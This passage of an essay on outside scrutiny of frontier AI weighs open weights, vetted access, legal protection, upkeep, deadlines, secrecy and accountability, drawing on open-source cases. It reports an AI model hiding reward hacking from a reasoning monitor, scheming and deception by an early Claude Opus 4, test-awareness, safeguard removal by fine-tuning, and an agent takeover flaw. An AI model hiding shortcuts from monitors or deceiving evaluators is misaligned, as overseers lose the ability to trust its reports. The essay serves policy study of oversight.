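Some findings depend on the history of a training run. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), describes a run in which training had put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google examined the run for signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly).

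The run was small and separate from any model that Google released. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words, fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning, and that the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them:

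| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a similar run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

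Outsiders could study the general effect by putting the same kind of pressure on an open model's reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025. But nobody outside Google could have discovered that it had happened in one of Google's runs. Outsiders would have needed to know what the scoring process had access to, and to have the model's reasoning from the beginning and end of training. Even full weights would not have been enough, because they record only the result of training. Outsiders know Google's figures only because Google chose to publish them, and they cannot check them.

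### The dispute over wider access

People who argue about access often combine two questions: whether companies should publish weights for everyone, and whether they should let selected outsiders study closed models.

One reason to publish model weights and company records is that outsiders can then correct errors. Neel Nanda used Kenneth Li's released model to correct the explanation of the Othello network, and nobody had to judge in advance whether his idea was worth trying. If a company makes a mistaken claim about a closed model, the person most likely to notice the mistake may never see the evidence.

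The other main argument for publishing weights is that neither a company nor a government can then refuse researchers access to the model. Whoever controls access to the strongest models also controls which questions outsiders can ask about them, and governments may want that control as much as companies do. In August 2026 The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* described a CNBC report that the US government had begun to decide which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

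But once a model's weights are public, nobody can refuse them to a criminal. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could respond by changing its service, but a developer can't change a copy of a model on a stranger's computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access may undermine safety, accepts that people can remove safeguards with very little computing power. It recommends testing before release, staged release and hidden marks that help trace a model's output, but concedes that skilled attackers often defeat such measures.

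A company also can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, which is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. The reason is weaker if equally capable weights are already public, because another set then adds little to what criminals can do.

Letting selected outsiders study a closed model creates much smaller risks, though theft is still one of them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluators, including model theft, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. Google supported the project, so the framework's attention to companies' worries is unsurprising, but some of the risks are real even when evaluators have only shallow access.

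Token probabilities, for instance, can reveal part of a model's design. At its last step, a model multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each list of scores may have 100,000 entries, but all the lists lie in a space with only d dimensions. Someone who can reconstruct enough of the scores can count the dimensions and learn d, the width of the network. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to closed OpenAI models in 2024. The width is useful to a competitor, but it is a very small part of what someone would need to copy the model.

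Misuse and irreversibility are strong arguments against publishing the most capable weights, but weak arguments against letting vetted researchers run experiments on a company's servers, because the company can log the work and stop it. But vetting requires somebody to decide in advance whose ideas deserve access, and peer production helped Nanda by not requiring that decision.

### Supervised access, legal protection and legal duties

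Hurel and colleagues propose controls that other industries already use. Evaluators would get only the access their task needs, for a limited time, and the company and the evaluators would share responsibility for security. Charnock and colleagues go further in their work on embedded assessments, proposing that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, remain in place continuously, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would have to keep some secrets, but the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

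Companies have accepted part of this. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. But the visits that had taken place by September were short and narrow in scope.

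Legal protection would help people who test models without an invitation. Companies' terms of use usually forbid attempts to get harmful output, and the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's standard policies apply even to safety researchers who receive its credits. A volunteer who tests a model's safeguards could therefore lose their account or be sued. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith and following rules for reporting what they find.

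Later that year the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the law against bypassing digital locks, concluding that the obstacles came mainly from other sources, such as companies' terms. In 2026 Charnock and colleagues still listed legal protection among the things evaluators and companies should agree on before an assessment. Researchers without such an agreement depend on the company's policy for protection.

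Governments have begun to require outside evaluation. The European Union's code of practice obliges companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in many cases, and to give those evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code does not define. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest three levels of access depending on how risky the model is, from text output with minimal information to full access to internals with extensive company records. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

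California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that its definition of these incidents was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in. So no law required OpenAI to report the most prominent incident of the year to California.

The European and Illinois rules give professional evaluators more work and a stronger position, but they don't give volunteers a right of access. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the outside auditor still gets access through a contract with the developer.

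## Upkeep, deadlines, secrecy and responsibility

Even if volunteers had the weights of every frontier model and free processors to run them on, they would still choose their own tasks and leave whenever they liked. Benkler counts this freedom among peer production's strengths, but it means nobody can promise that a tool will still work next year or that a test will be ready by Friday. A large, open group also struggles to keep a dangerous discovery secret, and if it overlooks a danger, no member is accountable.

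### Upkeep

Each addition to a shared tool creates work that comes back every year. When an AI company changes its programming interface, for example, someone has to repair every evaluation that relied on the old one. If contributors add a evaluations a year, and each needs u hours of repairs a year from then on, the repairs after t years take

a × u × t hours a year.

If a team adds 40 evaluations a year and each needs eight hours of repairs a year, repairs would take up all of the team's 1,600 annual hours after five years. Recruiting more people who only add evaluations would make this happen sooner.

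The best-known case of too little upkeep is OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for many websites. In April 2014 its developers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed, in a feature that lets two computers check that they are still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one letter, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and encryption keys.

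Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, described the project's finances in a post that Zeus News reproduced. OpenSSL had one full-time developer, Stephen Henson, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. He told LinuxInsider that the other contributors were "mostly part-time volunteers with full-time day jobs". Donations came to about $2,000 a year. An ACM Queue article estimated that this would buy roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code.

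The developers were short of time as well as money. They also took paid work at $250 an hour, and they had signed contracts worth about $100,000 that no qualified person had time to start. In the week after the news broke, about two hundred people donated a total of roughly $9,000, enough to pay for 36 hours of work at that rate.

Understaffing doesn't fully explain Heartbleed, though. The programmer who wrote the faulty code had co-written the specification for the feature, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed his work. Large companies and professional security researchers also missed the flaw for two years, although the code was public.

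After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation organised funding for two full-time developers for three years. By August 2023, according to OpenSSL (2023), more than 70 support contracts were paying for eight full-time staff. Sponsorship varied too much from year to year for the project to hire anyone with it. The contracts were steadier because customers got something specific for their money, such as help with outdated versions or with a security certificate that the US government requires.

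Many open-source projects still rely largely on unpaid work, as OpenSSL did in 2014. In 2024 Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them, and 60 percent said they were unpaid. Maintainers with pay were 55 percent more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift has an interest in that result, and companies may prefer to pay for projects that are already well run.

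The largest projects get their upkeep done because somebody pays for it. In its 2017 report on the kernel, the core of Linux, the Linux Foundation attributed 8.2 percent of recent changes to unpaid developers and 4.1 percent to people whose employers it couldn't identify. Nearly all the rest came from paid developers. On Wikipedia, volunteers write the articles while the Wikimedia Foundation pays for servers, software engineers and lawyers. The foundation spent about $178 million in the year to June 2024, including about $106 million on salaries and $3 million on web hosting.

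Peer production can include paid upkeep if someone with a budget needs the result. Companies pay for Linux's upkeep because their own products run on it. A popular evaluation program might attract money for the same reason. An archive of old experiments has fewer users who could fund it, even if a researcher badly needs it for a replication.

Neuronpedia has depended on grants instead. Johnny Lin started with three months of funding from an effective altruism fund. As it ran out in 2023, he was paying for servers and other bills himself and asking readers of a forum for another grant. He was also open to investors, but doubted that an AI safety game would return more than the stock market. In early 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, gave the project a year's funding, which let Lin work on it full-time. Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a large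 grant-maker, have since supported it too.

A year is short for a reference work, because links from papers to features on the site should work for much longer. Lin released Neuronpedia's code in 2025, so somebody else could now run a copy if the site closed, but they would have to pay to store and serve more than 60 million features.

### Deadlines

Volunteers can finish a Wikipedia article whenever they take an interest in it, but a pre-release test of a model has a fixed list of questions and usually has to end before the company ships. Suppose the list has ten parts, and each volunteer has an 80 percent chance of delivering on time. With one volunteer on each part, the chance of getting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With three on each part, it rises to 92 percent, but the project then needs 30 people, all with access to an unreleased model.

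Paid evaluators can put staff on a job the day it arrives. Even so, they have often had very little time:

| Work | Time and staff | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | About four weeks | The model, its full reasoning and some facts about its training |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's safeguards, 2025 | Repeated rounds from May | Versions with some safeguards off, and a safety monitor's reasoning |
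| Outside evaluators on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | One week | Early versions of the model |
| Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Twelve days before release | Two early versions of the model |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks, one employee | Part of the system that monitors internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Six days, three researchers | Company offices and records, but no queries to the main model |

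METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI were investigations inside a company rather than tests of a new model. Testers had been getting less time with new models before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with its next model, compared with six months for GPT-4.

A short testing window can rule out a formal assessment, as it did in Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received the first version on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In early tests, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo would have needed new experiments to learn more, and it decided there wasn't time. The European code's 20 business days might have been enough to try those experiments.

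UK AISI had a better arrangement with OpenAI because the work continued from one product to the next. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and it sent OpenAI over a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards. Its American counterpart found a flaw that let an attacker take over ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Repairs that fast require someone on each side who is at work and has the authority to act.

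Volunteers can still do a great deal for tests with a deadline, mostly by working before the deadline is set. UK AISI's staff can run tests that outsiders wrote for Inspect months earlier, without having to show those outsiders the new model. Linux keeps to a schedule in a similar way, by releasing a new version of the kernel every nine or ten weeks and leaving unfinished changes for the next one. Waiting works less well for safety tests, because a danger that testers find one release late may already have hurt someone.

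Some volunteers also meet deadlines that nobody could have planned for. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that the volunteer Ondřej Surý prepared installable packages when PHP, a programming language for websites, had to issue an emergency release a day early in October 2026. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), Daniel Scherzer, whom the PHP Foundation had taken on the month before, published the code at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep. The project had arranged for Scherzer's help but not for Surý's.

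### Secrecy

PHP was in a hurry because a secret had leaked. Secrets are a problem for peer production, which relies on letting anyone read a project's material. If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 5 percent for ten people, 39 percent for a hundred and 92 percent for five hundred.

Open-source developers deal with this through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, and everyone who knows agrees to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while the maintainers write a fix. They then publish the flaw and the fix together.

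In August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that strangers could take over servers running PHP, which some 70 percent of websites use. When a request used up its memory allowance, PHP abandoned whatever it was doing and left behind half-built data, which it later treated as complete. Daubois (2026) explains in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that an attacker only had to choose when the memory ran out. The fix let PHP finish building the data before it stopped the request. The developers completed it on 18 October, after changing 390 files.

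The embargo held for ten weeks, until two days before the planned release. On 20 October an anonymous post and screenshots of an attack tool spread online, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws. Chainguard, which supplies software packages to companies, also shipped fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive cited reports of attacks, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. The first attacks may still have come before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October.

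The leaked details were a poor guide for people trying to protect their sites. The most common advice was to switch off a setting tied to a second, related flaw. None of the articles Daubois read mentioned PHP's own first recommendation, which was to remove the memory limit temporarily so that an attacker couldn't choose when the memory ran out. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

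Still, the fix was ready when the secret got out, and PHP could publish it the next day. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concludes that the web largely escaped mass hacking. A leak in early September, before the developers had proposed a fix, would probably have been far worse. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left over from an incomplete October fix.

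The longer record of coordinated disclosure is also fairly good. Companies and groups that distribute Linux share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list, which limits embargoes to 14 days. Between 2019 and 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other people's software, gave developers 90 days to fix what it found. Linux developers met the deadline for 24 of 25 flaws and took 25 days on average, compared with 69 days for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. The flaws weren't equally difficult to fix, but open projects can handle secret flaws if they tell only a few people. OpenSSL brought its Heartbleed announcement forward by two days after a second team found the flaw and a leak became more likely.

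Some findings need to stay secret for much longer. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

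Unlike a flaw in a program, which an update can fix, a flaw in a cipher's mathematics requires its users to switch to a different cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and other organisations may take longer. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. Outside cryptographers could examine the July attacks, but they cannot check the December findings from the statement alone.

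Withholding a method makes sense while its potential victims can't protect themselves. But the joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods, so outsiders must trust the companies and the government to end the secrecy when the danger has passed. Project Zero's 90-day deadline removed that discretion. A date would be harder to set for cryptography, since nobody knows how long the slowest users will take to protect themselves.

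Safety researchers will face both situations. If a volunteer finds a prompt that makes a closed model give instructions for a weapon, the company can change its filters while the volunteer keeps quiet. Open-weight models have no equivalent of PHP's release day, because the developer can't change the copies already in circulation. Waiting gives other developers time to avoid the same fault, but it does little for anyone at risk from those copies. A volunteer group could publish that such a problem exists and how severe it is, and share the method only with people who need it. The group would have to decide who those people are, and so would no longer be fully open.

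### Responsibility

PHP's developers had noticed the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs or creating a new weakness. The team decided by consensus, and its members feared releasing the wrong repair. Work stalled and restarted for months. Nobody yet knew how to exploit the flaw, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had other duties.

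The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", and the team has begun to move to majority decisions. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team includes both volunteers and developers paid by the Foundation. Paying people therefore did not by itself settle who should decide. But once outsiders had shown how serious the flaw was, the paid staff could set aside all other work and work through weekends. The Foundation says this would have been impossible without its funding.

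In *The limits of peer production*, Kreiss, Finn and Turner (2011) defend bureaucracy, which peer production's admirers want to escape. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who described bureaucracy as a system of offices with written rules. An official has defined duties and must set personal preferences aside. If the official fails in those duties, anyone harmed can point to the rule and demand a remedy, and legislators can change the rule. In a volunteer network, the rules are often unwritten norms enforced by a few respected people, and someone who objects to a decision can do little except leave.

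Kreiss and colleagues also argue that bureaucracies are better at meeting recurring needs, such as monitoring drug safety. They have money, trained staff and routines that continue even when people lose enthusiasm. Testing every new frontier model is another such need, and volunteers, unlike inspectors, have no duty to test a model that looks dull.

Benkler argues in his handbook chapter that decentralised production can be stable and sustain itself. Linux dates from 1991 and Wikipedia from 2001, so both have outlived many companies. But Linux has paid maintainers, Wikipedia has a foundation and administrators, and Kreiss and colleagues noted in 2011 that Wikipedia was turning to formal roles. These projects lasted partly by becoming more like the organisations Weber described.

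Kreiss and colleagues admit that real bureaucracies seldom work as they do on paper. In safety testing, the main danger is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to see unreleased models. Because OpenAI had shared confidential information about GPT-5, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. An evaluator that is also paid by the company has even more to lose by offending it.

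Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this system for about half of them. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Governments could try the same combination for AI evaluators. Volunteers who study open models are already partly independent, because they need nothing from the developer and can publish what its hired evaluators leave out.

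However, neither volunteers nor hired evaluators can stop a release. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic was free to ignore this advice, but it changed the model and released a later version in May.

The European Commission has had the power to insist since 2 August 2026, when it could begin to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can

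1. require a company to hand over documents and other information about a model;
2. evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code, if the documents are insufficient or it suspects a risk on a European scale;
3. require the company to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
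4. fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

These powers have limits. A company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission will often act only after people have started using it. A recall can take a closed model off the European market but does little about an open one. The Commission also has to notice a problem before it can investigate.

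Volunteers and independent researchers can help here. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission and can send it a formal alert about a model that may pose a specific risk across Europe. An alert is one of the grounds on which the Commission can evaluate a model. A researcher in Nairobi who shows that an open-weight model has a hidden dangerous ability has no authority over anyone, but the panel can read the work and repeat the experiment, which is easier if the code and data are public.

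Publicity can also make companies change without any regulator. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph did much worse on women with darker skin. They named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the programs again the following year, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for the same group. Their programs might have been improving as well, but the size of the change at the three named companies suggests that the criticism had an effect.

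Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the programs' answers to a set of photographs, and the companies could fix the fault without giving up a product. A company will have much more trouble acting on a finding that its most profitable model is unsafe to sell. It may also dispute the evidence, and if the evidence is in its own weights or training records, outsiders will need a regulator that can demand them.
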